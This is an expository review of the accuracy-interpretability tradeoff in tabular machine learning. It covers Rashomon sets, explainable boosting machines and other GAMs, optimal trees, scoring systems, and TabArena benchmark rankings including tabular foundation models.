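In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace large Rashomon sets to noise in the outcomes. For example, whether a released prisoner reoffends within two years depends partly on events that the data don't record, such as finding a job.

Part of the effect is plain arithmetic. Suppose that chance flips each outcome with probability *ρ*, whatever the inputs. A model with error *e* on the clean outcomes then has an error of

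$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,e$$

If 20% of outcomes are flipped, a perfect model is wrong 20% of the time, and a model that was wrong 5% of the time is wrong 23% of the time. The gap between their error rates shrinks from five percentage points to three. The gap between any two models in the class shrinks by the same factor, so more models fall within any fixed margin of the best.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues describe a longer path from noise to simple models, in four steps.

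1. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, flipping 20% of the outcomes raises the error to 26% and roughly doubles the variance of its right-or-wrong score, from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. More variance means a larger gap between performance on the training data and on new data.
3. The analyst notices this gap when testing on held-out cases and switches to a simpler class. On four real datasets with added noise, the tree depth that did best in such tests went down as the noise went up.
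4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good. The Rashomon ratio was higher for shallow trees than for deep ones on 14 datasets, and higher for linear models with few inputs than for those with more on six.

They argue that this larger share may let the analyst pick an even simpler model. In a separate experiment that did not involve an analyst, the researchers flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted the good trees of a fixed depth each time. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise.

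They also prove two special cases. One concerns trees of different depths and assumes, among other things, that every leaf of every good tree correctly classifies a clear majority of its cases. The other concerns ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, with noise in the inputs instead of the outcomes. Semenova, Chen and colleagues write that the support for the general link between noise and large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

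A high Rashomon ratio does not by itself show that a class contains an accurate model, because the ratio compares each model only with the best one in its own class. On the two-input problem, every tree with a single question is right exactly half the time, so they all tie for best and the ratio is 100%, even though all of them are useless. The evidence that the simpler class predicts well comes from the third step, in which the analyst tests both classes on held-out data and finds that the simpler one does at least as well. The theory explains why that result should be common with noisy data, but the analyst still has to run the test.

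Rudin draws a bolder conclusion, that the Rashomon effect "nullifies" Breiman's conflict between accuracy and simplicity. The argument requires enough noise to produce many good models and a simple class that can represent the complex one well enough. The conclusion is reasonable when both conditions hold, but noise alone isn't enough. If chance flips 20% of the outcomes in the two-input problem, the best linear rule trails the tree by 15 points instead of 25, and even at 45% it trails by 2.5. Noise isn't necessary either, since a simple model perfectly solves the noiseless nine-input problem.

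The second condition also depends on what counts as simple. Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per input. Rudin suggests that Breiman had in mind only linear models and CART trees. A curve can represent a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off, which a linear model's single weight for age cannot do. Rudin's wider definition covers far more models, so requiring simplicity should reduce accuracy less.

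Rudin expects the argument to fail, or at least weaken, where the inputs determine the answer, as when a photograph clearly shows a chair. This would explain why complex networks dominate computer vision but, in Rudin's view, have made little difference on noisy tabular problems.

### Putting a price on interpretability

Other researchers assume that interpretability may reduce accuracy and try to calculate by how much. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, treat reading a model as a sequence of small steps, such as adding one coefficient to a linear model or one question to a tree. In the simplest version of their measure, a model that takes fewer steps is more interpretable. The price of interpretability is then the extra error of the best model that stays within a given number of steps.

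In their toy example, a linear model estimates a child's age from height and weight, which are strongly correlated. With no inputs, the mean squared error is 2.04. The best model using height alone reduces this to 0.42, and the best model using both inputs, 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight on standardised scales, reduces it to 0.25. Leaving out weight raises the error by 0.17.

The number of steps doesn't capture everything that makes a model easy to follow. The accurate model subtracts weight, although heavier children are usually older. Adding the weight term first gives an intermediate model with an error of 4.74, which is worse than no model at all. Adding height first gives an error of 1.13. The most accurate first step has an error of 0.42, but adding a second step without revising the first can only reduce the error to 0.39. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore use a family of measures,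 with a setting for how much the intermediate models count. Changing the setting changes which models lie on the accuracy-interpretability frontier, where neither quality can improve without loss of the other. The same data can therefore give different trade-offs between accuracy and interpretability, depending on what a reader finds hard.

A frontier of this kind also can't slope the other way, because allowing more steps only adds options. The best achievable fit therefore improves or stays the same, as in the subset argument. The error in the toy example measures fit to the data at hand, which leaves out estimation error. The shorter model fits those children worse by 0.17, but it might still do better on the next group.

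Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability is inherent. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) calls the loss of expressivity, the range of patterns a model can represent, a "fundamental 'cost'" of interpretable models. Its spectrum runs from formulas that a physicist chooses and fits to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Barbiero's *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls the tradeoff with accuracy "an artefact of model design". Barbiero derives interpretable models from a set of formal symmetries, argues that these symmetries are compatible with full expressivity, and reports language models that satisfy them and perform as well as equivalent opaque models.

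The two positions are closer than they sound, because expressivity affects only the approximation error, and a formula that is the right physical law has none. The physics paper often recommends the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough. Barbiero's result is evidence against an unavoidable loss of accuracy if one accepts the symmetries as a definition of interpretability. It does not show whether people can follow a model that satisfies the symmetries, which would take experiments with readers.

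### A cost in computing time

Even when a simple model is exactly as accurate as a complex one, finding it can be much harder. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "predict disease if A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. A person can read such a rule, but unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, no algorithm can reliably learn these rules in time that grows only moderately with the number of inputs.

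The difficulty disappears if the analyst accepts a different format. The analyst can rewrite every such rule as a single long list of conditions, each of the form "u or v or w", all of which must hold. If the data contain no errors, learning the list is easy: the analyst starts with every possible condition and deletes those that some sick patient violates. With 100 yes-or-no inputs there are 200 basic statements, two for each input (on and off), and so 8 million possible conditions. The long list can express every rule that the short format can, but its learning guarantee requires more data. Restricting the analyst to the readable format does not reduce accuracy in principle, but it makes the search intractable.

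The same problem occurs in real software, in a milder form. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares ordinary decision trees, which are built one question at a time, with trees from GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best small tree. GOSDT's trees had far fewer leaves but took up to a hundred times as long to compute. Even so, on the FICO credit data, Rudin and colleagues needed only 8.1 seconds to obtain a seven-leaf tree that was about as accurate as the best black-box models.

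Listing every good tree, known as the Rashomon set, is more demanding than finding only the best one. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, write that computing the whole set still takes "immense memory and runtime resources", even for small trees. Their algorithm approximates the set instead, and regularly recovers almost all of it while cutting time and memory by orders of magnitude.

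## How do modern interpretable models work?

The readable end of the conventional ordering has only two classes, decision trees and linear models. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, likewise give logistic regression, naive Bayes (another simple classifier) and single decision trees as examples of intelligible models. Both lists leave out the strongest interpretable models for tabular data, which belong to three families:

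- Generalized additive models (GAMs) replace each weight of a linear model with a curve.
- Sparse optimal trees are small decision trees that a program finds by comparing whole trees instead of choosing one question at a time.
- Scoring systems are cards with a few whole-number points to add up.

The conventional ordering nominally covers optimal trees, which are decision trees, and scoring systems, which are linear models. But it gives each class one position, regardless of how well the software searches within that class. Much of the software discussed below is also newer than DARPA's 2016 chart.

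*Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that every linear model is also a GAM, because a straight line is one possible curve. The best GAM is therefore at least as accurate on future cases as the best linear model.

### One curve per input

A GAM with pair terms has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

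The intercept *β*₀ is the starting score. Each function *f_i* turns the value of one input into a number, and each *f_ij* does the same for a chosen pair of inputs. The model adds these numbers to the intercept, and the link function *g* relates the total to the expected outcome *E*[*y*]. For yes-or-no outcomes, *g* is usually the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the total converts to a probability as in logistic regression. For a quantity such as blood pressure, the total can be the prediction.

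Suppose a GAM for heart disease has an intercept of −1.0. For patient G, its curves add 0.8 for being 60, 0.3 for a heart rate of 145 and −0.1 for having no chest pain during exercise. The total is −1.0 + 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%.

The contributions add up in log-odds, so the same contribution can change the probability by different amounts. Subtracting 0.8 from patient G's total of 0 lowers the probability from 50% to 31%, while subtracting 0.8 from a total of 3 lowers it only from 95% to 90%.

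A reader can graph each *f_i* with the input on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) calls such graphs "an exact description" of how a GAM computes a prediction, whereas a post-hoc explanation of a deep network may not be exact. Pair terms need a heat map, a coloured grid with one input along each side, and the same paper accepts that they make a model more accurate but somewhat less interpretable.

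### How an Explainable Boosting Machine learns its curves

Statisticians first fitted GAMs with splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced along with a software package of the same name, builds its curves from small trees instead. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the basic procedure. The software sorts the values of each input into bins, then grows a shallow tree using only the first input. It multiplies the tree's output by a small learning rate and adds the result to that input's curve. Next, it fits a tree to the remaining errors using only the second input, and does the same for each of the other inputs before returning to the first.

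In a simplified example of the first cycle on patients A to F, with a learning rate of 0.1, the first tree splits heart rate at 138 beats per minute, as in the earlier gradient boosting example. The learning rate shrinks the tree's output to 0.05 below that point and −0.025 above it. The tree for chest pain, fitted to the remaining errors, adds 0.016 for patients with pain and −0.016 for those without. The tree for age splits at 62 and adds 0.05 above and −0.025 below. Patient G's score after one cycle is −0.07. In later cycles the trees can split at other values, which adds steps to the curves.

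An EBM may go through thousands of training cycles, but nobody has to read thousands of trees. Every heart-rate tree depends only on heart rate, so the software can add them together bin by bin into one table with a number for each range of heart rates. The heart-rate curve is a plot of this table. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, a prediction then takes only one lookup per term and an addition. The trees of an ordinary boosted model can't be combined this way, because one tree may use both heart rate and age.

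InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* lists the software's default settings. The trees for single inputs have two leaves, each input has at most 1,024 bins, and the learning rate for classification is 0.015. The software holds out 15% of the rows to decide when to stop training. It repeats the whole process on 14 samples of the data, averages the curves, and uses the spread between repetitions for error bars.

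The cycling is meant to deal with correlated inputs. If two columns contain much the same information, a method that always picks the most useful column may give all the credit to one of them, whereas cycling in small steps gives both a share. Since February 2024, however, the software has by default mixed the cycles with steps that pick the most useful column. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, this can improve accuracy but may change the learned graphs.

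After fitting a curve for each input, the model can add terms for pairs of inputs. With 30 inputs there are 435 possible pairs, too many to fit and read. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) ranks them with a method called FAST. For each pair, FAST makes one cut in each input, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average remaining error in each quadrant. It tries all combinations of cuts and scores the pair by the lowest squared error it can reach. It keeps running totals of the errors so that it doesn't have to go through all the rows again for every cut.

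The two-input problem, where the outcome is "yes" when exactly one input is on, shows why this works. The single curves are flat, so the remaining errors are +0.5 in two opposite quadrants and −0.5 in the other two. Subtracting each quadrant's average removes these errors completely, so the pair gets the best possible score. Correlated inputs can distort the ranking, though. If inputs 2 and 3 interact and input 1 closely follows input 3, then inputs 1 and 2 can look like an interacting pair.

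According to Caruana's 2020 tutorial slides, the user chooses how many pairs to add, and the software freezes the single curves and boosts the chosen pairs in the same round-robin way. The user can therefore trade interpretability for accuracy within a single model class. For regression with 100 inputs, the default in InterpretML's guide is 500 pair terms. According to the guide, accuracy is best on average with 25 to 50 times as many pair terms as inputs, but that would mean at least 2,500 heat maps here, which is too many to interpret. Lou and colleagues had found that GAMs with only a small number of pair terms were almost as accurate as the best complex models on their datasets.

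EBMs can also be long because they have at least one term for every input, whereas ordinary boosted trees can ignore a useless column, as *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) points out. An EBM trained on a table with 800 columns has at least 800 graphs unless the analyst prunes the model.

### Why equally accurate GAMs can disagree

A GAM's graph describes the model exactly but may misrepresent the real relationship between a feature and the outcome. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted several kinds of GAM to ten datasets. The four best kinds had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, but their curves often differed.

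On one of the datasets, Chang and colleagues compare three models that predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended. The models' AUCs are between 0.742 and 0.745. One model is a variant of the EBM that always boosts the most useful input next. Its curve for race is almost flat, which suggests no racial bias in the data, while a spline GAM shows a strong effect of race. The spline GAM also shows risk increasing strongly with the length of a defendant's stay in jail, while the third model, FLAM, shows no effect of length of stay.

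Correlated inputs are one cause. If race is correlated with other columns, a model can leave race out and get the same information from those columns, and its predictions will hardly change. The graph for race then shows only that the model doesn't use that column directly. Leaving inputs out can also make predictions worse for small groups. On a dataset of incomes, the variant that favours the most useful inputs had a prediction loss 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

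The other cause is the shape that each method tends to produce. Splines are smooth, FLAM penalises differences between neighbouring values and so draws flat lines, and trees make jumps. On intensive-care records, the EBM's curve for a measure of lung function shows a sharp drop in the risk of death at 332. Doctors rarely took this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the population average, which was 332. The spline could not bend sharply enough to show the drop, and it distorted the curve from 300 to 600.

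Trees can also produce jumps that aren't real. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from smooth curves, the tree-based GAMs showed an abrupt jump in risk at a blood pressure of 225. They recommend tree-based GAMs overall, partly because these models use more of the inputs. But in their worst-case test of how well each method recovers known curves, FLAM scored 54 out of 100 and the EBM scored 38.

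Even a single method can produce many different models that perform comparably. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained EBMs on bicycle rentals with 92 combinations of settings. The models performed comparably but differed in which inputs they used, how many pair terms they had, how finely they divided each input and whether some curves were constrained to only rise or only fall. They all belong to the Rashomon set described in the previous section. An analyst using a GAM to learn about the world therefore has a reason to fit several and see which features of the curves persist.

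### Searching for a whole tree

CART is greedy: it chooses one split at a time and, although it may prune the tree afterwards, never goes back to replace a bad first question. Optimal-tree methods such as GOSDT instead look for the tree *f* that minimises

$$\text{error}(f) + C \times \text{number of leaves}(f)$$

where the analyst chooses the penalty *C*. Suppose *C* is 0.01, so each leaf costs as much as one percentage point of error. A tree with four leaves and 20% error scores 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24. A tree with nine leaves and 17% error scores 0.17 + 0.09 = 0.26, so the smaller tree wins. If *C* is below 0.006, the larger one wins.

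There are far too many trees to check one by one, but the penalty lets the program rule out most of them without checking them. Once it has found a tree that scores 0.24, no tree with 24 or more leaves can do better, because the penalty alone would be at least 0.24. Splitting a leaf whose errors amount to less than 1% of all cases can't improve the score either, because the extra leaf adds more to the penalty than the split could remove in errors. Asking about heart rate and then age can lead to the same group of patients as asking in the opposite order, so the program solves the problem for that group once and reuses the answer.

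Rudin, Chen and colleagues compare the two approaches on an artificial dataset known as Monk 2:

| Method | Leaves | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 16 | 75.7% | 69.4% |
| GOSDT | 9 | 81.1% | 73.2% |

The optimal tree is smaller and more accurate, though a single example doesn't show how often this happens. When a greedy tree does badly, the analyst can't tell whether a tree is the wrong kind of model or whether a better tree of the same size exists. A full search rules out the second possibility, at least for the training data and the cut-off points the program considered.

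Finding the best tree takes a lot of computation. The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and the time often grows exponentially with the number of columns. In 2021, according to Rudin, Chen and colleagues, the best programs could handle thousands of rows and tens of yes-or-no columns in about ten minutes. Numerical columns lengthen the search because each possible cut becomes a separate yes-or-no column. A heart-rate column with 100 different values has 99 possible cuts. Considering only some of the cuts saves time, but the program may then miss the best tree.

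### Scoring systems

A scoring system is a linear model that a person can use without a computer. Rudin, Chen and colleagues reproduce this card for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |
| **Refer for a test if the total is above 1** | |

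A woman of 65 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 27 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the doctor refers her. Without high blood pressure she would score −2. A reader can also see from the card within a few minutes that any one of the listed risk factors is enough to refer a man, while a woman needs at least eight points from them. Some cards, known as risk scores, come with a second table that converts the total into a probability.

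People have made such cards since at least the 1920s, using expert judgement, manual selection of inputs and rounding. Rounding can ruin a good model. Suppose logistic regression gives two inputs weights of 5.3 and 6.1 and twenty others 0.25 each. The small weights add up to 5, almost as much as the first input's weight, but they all round to zero.

Newer methods search directly for the best whole-number points by minimising the prediction loss plus a penalty for each input on the card. If each point value is a whole number between, for example, −10 and 10, even ten inputs allow about 17 trillion cards. Standard solvers for whole-number problems can rule out large groups of cards at once, but they can't handle the curved loss function of logistic regression. The RiskSLIM method therefore approximates the curve from below with straight lines, adding more as the search goes on. In 2021 it could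 handle thousands of rows and tens of columns within an hour, which is slow for a doctor who wants to change a requirement and try again.

### What each family cannot represent

The two toy problems from the previous section, along with a risk that rises steadily with age, show how differently the families behave.

| Model | "Yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on | "Yes" if most of nine inputs are on | Risk rises steadily with age |
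|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, single curves only | at most 75% right | exact, nine simple curves | one curve |
| GAM with pair terms | exact, one heat map | exact, nine simple curves | one curve |
| Decision tree | exact, 4 leaves | exact, 252 leaves | one leaf per step |
| Scoring system | at most 75% right | exact, one point per input | one row per step |

A GAM with pair terms still can't represent every pattern. For example, if the outcome is "yes" when an odd number of three inputs are on, no GAM with only single and pair terms gets every case right, because knowing any two inputs gives no information about the outcome. A tree can get every case right, but it needs eight leaves. Trees also suit outcomes with more than two options, such as a choice between several treatments, which GAMs and scoring systems don't handle naturally.

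As a rule of thumb, Rudin, Chen and colleagues recommend trees for categorical data with complicated interactions, GAMs for numerical data with at most pairwise interactions, and scoring systems for cards that people need to memorise. None of these interpretable model classes can represent the others' best models at a readable size, so a comparison that includes only one of them can overstate the accuracy lost by requiring interpretability.

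### Changing the inputs instead of the model

An analyst can often avoid these limits by adding a column, as in the two toy problems. This is called feature engineering, and it blurs the boundaries between model classes. For example, a GAM made of steps is equivalent to a logistic regression in which each bracket of each input has its own column.

Finer brackets don't always help, because each bracket needs enough data. Chang and colleagues tried logistic regression on inputs cut into as many as 255 brackets, each with its own weight. The AUC rose from 0.909 to 0.927 on the income data but fell from 0.785 to 0.774 on one set of intensive-care records, and the average over ten datasets hardly changed. The EBM did better on average, at 0.866 against 0.852. One likely reason is that each of its small trees adjusts a whole range of neighbouring brackets together, while the bracketed regression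 fits each bracket's weight separately, even for ages as close as 60 and 61.

Engineered inputs can also make a model harder to interpret without changing its class. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, replaces the original columns with weighted mixtures of them. A linear model on the mixtures still has one weight per column, but a column might now be 0.6 times age minus 0.5 times heart rate plus multiples of eleven other measurements. An analyst could even use a neural network's output as the only column and give it a weight of 1. The result is formally a linear model, but it is exactly as accurate as the network and just as hard to follow. A linear model's interpretability therefore depends on whether the reader can understand its columns.

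### Using a black box to design a readable model

Several methods train a black box to find useful structure in the data, then leave the black box out of the final model. One is SAFE, introduced in *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020). It plots the black box's average prediction against each input, divides the input's range into brackets where the plot changes level, and fits a logistic regression to the brackets.

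The results were mixed. On a dataset of electricity prices, SAFE raised the AUC of logistic regression from 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the best boosted trees. On tic-tac-toe positions, where plain logistic regression was perfect, SAFE lowered its AUC to 0.82 or less. SAFE treats inputs one at a time, so it can't pass on an interaction between them. On another of the Monk problems, in which the answer depends partly on whether two columns match, a support vector machine scored 1.00 and the regression built from it scored 0.71. Each tree in the paper's boosted models made just one split, so by the bin-by-bin argument above, these models were also GAMs, though presented as black boxes.

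Two methods from 2026 address interactions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* objects to heat maps because they spread the effect of one input over several graphs. Its models, called CALMs, can give an input several curves, each for a different region of the data. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals and the day-off curve subtracts 122, while a plain GAM has to average the two effects.

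To find the regions, the method trains boosted trees and measures how much the effect of each input varies from row to row. Where the effect varies a lot, it grows a small tree on the other inputs to separate the rows into groups with similar effects. It keeps only the trees that matter most for reproducing the black box's predictions, then fits the curves to the real data. By default, each input can have up to four curves. Two other inputs can define a region, so CALMs can capture some three-way interactions that pair terms miss.

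On 24 datasets, CALMs were never clearly less accurate than an EBM without pair terms. Compared with an EBM with pair terms, they were more accurate on one dataset, tied on 12 and less accurate on 11, so the paper's description of the two as "broadly comparable" in accuracy is generous. CALMs were more compact, with about eight extra curves on average where the EBM had 14 or 15 heat maps. In a study, 25 participants answered 54% of questions correctly from the curves and 34% from the heat maps, although everyone saw the two in the same order. In a CALM where the hour also determines which temperature curve applies, changing the hour can make the prediction jump in a way that the hour's own curve doesn't include, so the graph has to mark the jump with a dotted line. Fitting a CALM took a median of 21 seconds on a laptop, compared with four seconds for an EBM.

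In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) keep the EBM but replace FAST with TabDistill, a method that uses the tabular foundation model TabPFN. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many datasets, and it predicts on a new table by taking that table's training rows as input. TabDistill applies a post-hoc explanation method to TabPFN's predictions to find which combinations of inputs matter for each row. It then gives the most frequent combinations to the EBM as terms.

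They tested this on 79 datasets, comparing nine methods for selecting one to eight interactions. TabDistill's average rank was 3.5 for regression and 3.1 for classification, against 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST. Ranks don't show how large the gains in accuracy were, and the advantage shrank as the number of interactions grew. The datasets were small, with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten inputs, so there were at most 36 possible pairs. Unlike FAST, TabDistill can also select three-way interactions, but a three-way term can't be shown on a single heat map. In a separate comparison of six models on regression data, the EBM with TabDistill's interactions ranked ahead of boosted trees on average, and TabPFN itself ranked first.

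## How do the model classes rank on tabular data today?

TabPFN ranked first in that last comparison, but the comparison covered only six models and small regression tables. Broader benchmarks can test claim (a), the accuracy ranking from deep networks down to linear models. Researchers have published such benchmarks for more than thirty years, and the winner has changed several times.

### Earlier benchmarks

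In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993), Robert Holte compared decision trees with rules that use only one input. On most of the 16 datasets, the one-input rules were only a few percentage points less accurate. David Hand made a similar case for linear models in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). On ten datasets, he measured how much methods improved on always guessing the most common class. A linear method from the 1930s achieved most of the improvement of the best method known. Hand added that the remaining gains could easily vanish in practice, because populations change after the data is collected.

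Fernández-Delgado and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2014, with 179 classifiers on 121 datasets. On average, the best random forest reached 94.1% of the highest accuracy any classifier achieved on each dataset. A support vector machine reached 92.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Neural networks and boosted ensembles ranked below both.

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, now the main programs for gradient-boosted trees, appeared soon afterwards and took the lead. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2022) and Grinsztajn and colleagues (2022) found boosted trees more accurate than deep networks on typical tables. McElfresh and colleagues (2023) ranked CatBoost first, though the gap between trees and networks was negligible on many of their datasets. Benchmarks from the several years after DARPA's 2016 chart therefore suggest that it reversed the order of the top two classes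 for tabular data.

### How TabArena compares models

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared models on a newly selected set of datasets and put the results on a public leaderboard, to which developers can add new models. They examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51, of which 38 are for classification and 13 for regression. They dropped duplicates, artificial data, data derived from images, tables with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training rows, and datasets that nobody had published for a real prediction task. Only one of Shwartz-Ziv and Armon's 11 datasets met these criteria, along with 12 of Grinsztajn and colleagues' 47 and 13 of McElfresh and colleagues' 196.

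The 16 initial models were five tree ensembles, the EBM, five conventional neural networks, three tabular foundation models, a linear model and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar known cases. The list has no support vector machine or single decision tree.

For a table with 9,000 rows, the software first holds out a third of the rows for testing. It divides the other 6,000 into eight parts and trains eight copies of the model, each on a different seven parts, checking each copy on the remaining part. It then averages the eight copies' predictions for the held-out rows. The software runs most models with their default settings and with 200 random combinations of settings, each with a time limit of an hour. It does the same with each of the other two thirds held out, then repeats everything with new random divisions until it has nine test sets. Tables with fewer than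 2,500 rows get 30 test sets, because chance affects the results more when there are few rows.

Each model can therefore have up to three entries on the leaderboard. The default entry uses the model's original settings, and the tuned entry uses the combination of settings that scored best in validation on the training data. The "tuned and ensembled" entry uses a weighted average of the predictions from several combinations. Most foundation models have only a default entry.

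Ensembling can change which model ranks first. In 2025, CatBoost ranked first among tuned models. After ensembling, TabM, a neural network, ranked first, followed by LightGBM, RealMLP (another neural network) and CatBoost. Earlier benchmarks mostly compared models without this kind of ensembling, which may be one reason tree-based models looked further ahead of neural networks.

### Reading an Elo rating

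The 51 datasets use different measures of error, so the leaderboard counts wins instead of averaging scores. On each test set, every model either beats or loses to every other one. The software gives each model a rating *R*, chosen so that the formula

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

matches the recorded wins as closely as possible. Chess players' Elo ratings work the same way. Only differences between ratings matter, so Erickson and colleagues fix the scale by giving the default random forest 1000 points.

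The ratings below come from Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the official leaderboard on 10 June 2026. They use the default entries for the two foundation models and the default forest, and the tuned and ensembled entries for the rest. The last column applies the formula to the EBM.

| Model | Type | Elo | Expected wins for the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | foundation model | 1673 | 9% |
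| TabICLv2 | foundation model | 1596 | 13% |
| RealMLP | conventional network | 1513 | 20% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1433 | 28% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1417 | 30% |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1375 | 36% |
| EBM | generalized additive model | 1272 | – |
| Random forest | ensemble | 1171 | 64% |
| Random forest, default | ensemble | 1000 | 83% |
| Linear model | linear | 962 | 86% |

LightGBM, for example, is 161 points ahead of the EBM. Since 10^(161/400) is about 2.5, the EBM should win 1 in 3.5 comparisons, or 28%. These percentages are averages over all the datasets, and on one particular table the EBM may win every time or never.

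A model's rating also depends on which other models are rated with it. LightGBM's rating fell from 1433 in June to 1410 in the October leaderboard that *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, after many strong models had been added. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) rates only 37 methods on the same 51 datasets and gives LightGBM 1483, the tuned forest 1207 and the linear model 1033. Ratings from different lists are therefore not directly comparable, though the order of these three models is the same in both.

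Codesota says the EBM gives up 161 points for "full interpretability", but the EBM's score of 1272 is for an average of many EBMs with different settings. A single readable EBM might score lower. If the settings select different pairs of inputs, a reader of the averaged model has to study all of those pairs. For classification, an average of the models' probabilities is also no longer exactly a sum of curves on the log-odds scale.

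Achieving LightGBM's 1433 also takes a lot of work. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a paper by the model's developers, reproduces a September leaderboard in which LightGBM scores 1178 with default settings and 1404 after tuning and ensembling. That 226-point difference is larger than LightGBM's lead over the EBM in June. An analyst who runs LightGBM with default settings may well do worse than one who puts work into an EBM.

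### Wins and distances

Elo ratings don't reflect the size of a win. Suppose model A beats model B on nine datasets out of ten, each time by 0.001 in AUC, and loses on the tenth by 0.1. A would lead by 382 Elo points, even though B has the higher average AUC and most users would notice a difference only on the tenth dataset.

TabArena therefore also reports a measure of distance called improvability. As *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains, it is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the error of the method in question:

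$$\text{improvability} = 100 \times \frac{\text{error} - \text{error of the best method}}{\text{error}}$$

The software computes this for each test and then averages the results. Zero means that no method did better. Because the best method can differ between datasets, the measure shows how much someone would gain by always knowing which model to pick.

This measure also has a distortion, because it magnifies small differences between models that are nearly perfect. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If one model has an AUC of 0.997 and the best has 0.998, the errors are 0.003 and 0.002, and the improvability is 33%. With AUCs of 0.700 and 0.701, the same difference gives an improvability of 0.3%. Prior Labs attributes most of the remaining gap between TabPFN-3.5 and a rival to two datasets with AUCs above 0.997, one about contaminated hazelnut spread and one about bankruptcies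 in Poland.

In Prior Labs' table, improvability is 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5, 14.3% for RealMLP and 16.4% for LightGBM. On the 36 smaller datasets, TabPFN-3.5 leads CatBoost by 447 Elo points, and their improvabilities are 9.0% and 18.2%. On the 15 larger ones, with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows, the lead is 693 points, and the improvabilities are 2.1% and 10.9%. The improvability gap is about 9 percentage points in both groups, but the Elo gap grows because TabPFN-3.5 wins more consistently on the larger datasets, probably because chance affects fewer of the comparisons there.

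### How neural networks reached the top

A conventional neural network starts from random numbers and learns only from the user's table, which may have 1,000 rows. Developers train a tabular foundation model in advance, usually on artificial tables. *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI, 2026) describes the method. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, with a random formula for each link, and generates rows from it. Some of the quantities in the diagram become the columns and one becomes the outcome. The program hides the outcome in some of the rows, and training adjusts the network to predict the hidden values from the rest of the table. The process then repeats with a new diagram and table. According to Codesota, TabPFN's second version was trained on about 100 million such tables.

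After that, the network's weights stay fixed. The user's labelled rows and the new row go in together, and the prediction comes out in one pass, with no training and no settings to choose. The pretraining pushes the network towards the ideal answer

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \varphi)\, p(\varphi \mid D)\, d\varphi$$

Here *D* is the labelled table, *x* the new row, *y* its outcome and *φ* one process that could have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, giving more weight to those that fit *D* well. Nobody can calculate this integral for realistic processes, so the network approximates it. The quality of the approximation depends on how closely the real table resembles the artificial ones.

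Pretraining should mainly reduce estimation error, one of the three parts of error described earlier. The network can represent very complicated patterns, but pretraining biases it toward plausible ones, so it needs fewer rows to learn the pattern in a new dataset. Early results fit this explanation. In 2025, TabPFN's second version led by a large margin on the 33 TabArena datasets within its limits of 10,000 training rows and 500 inputs.

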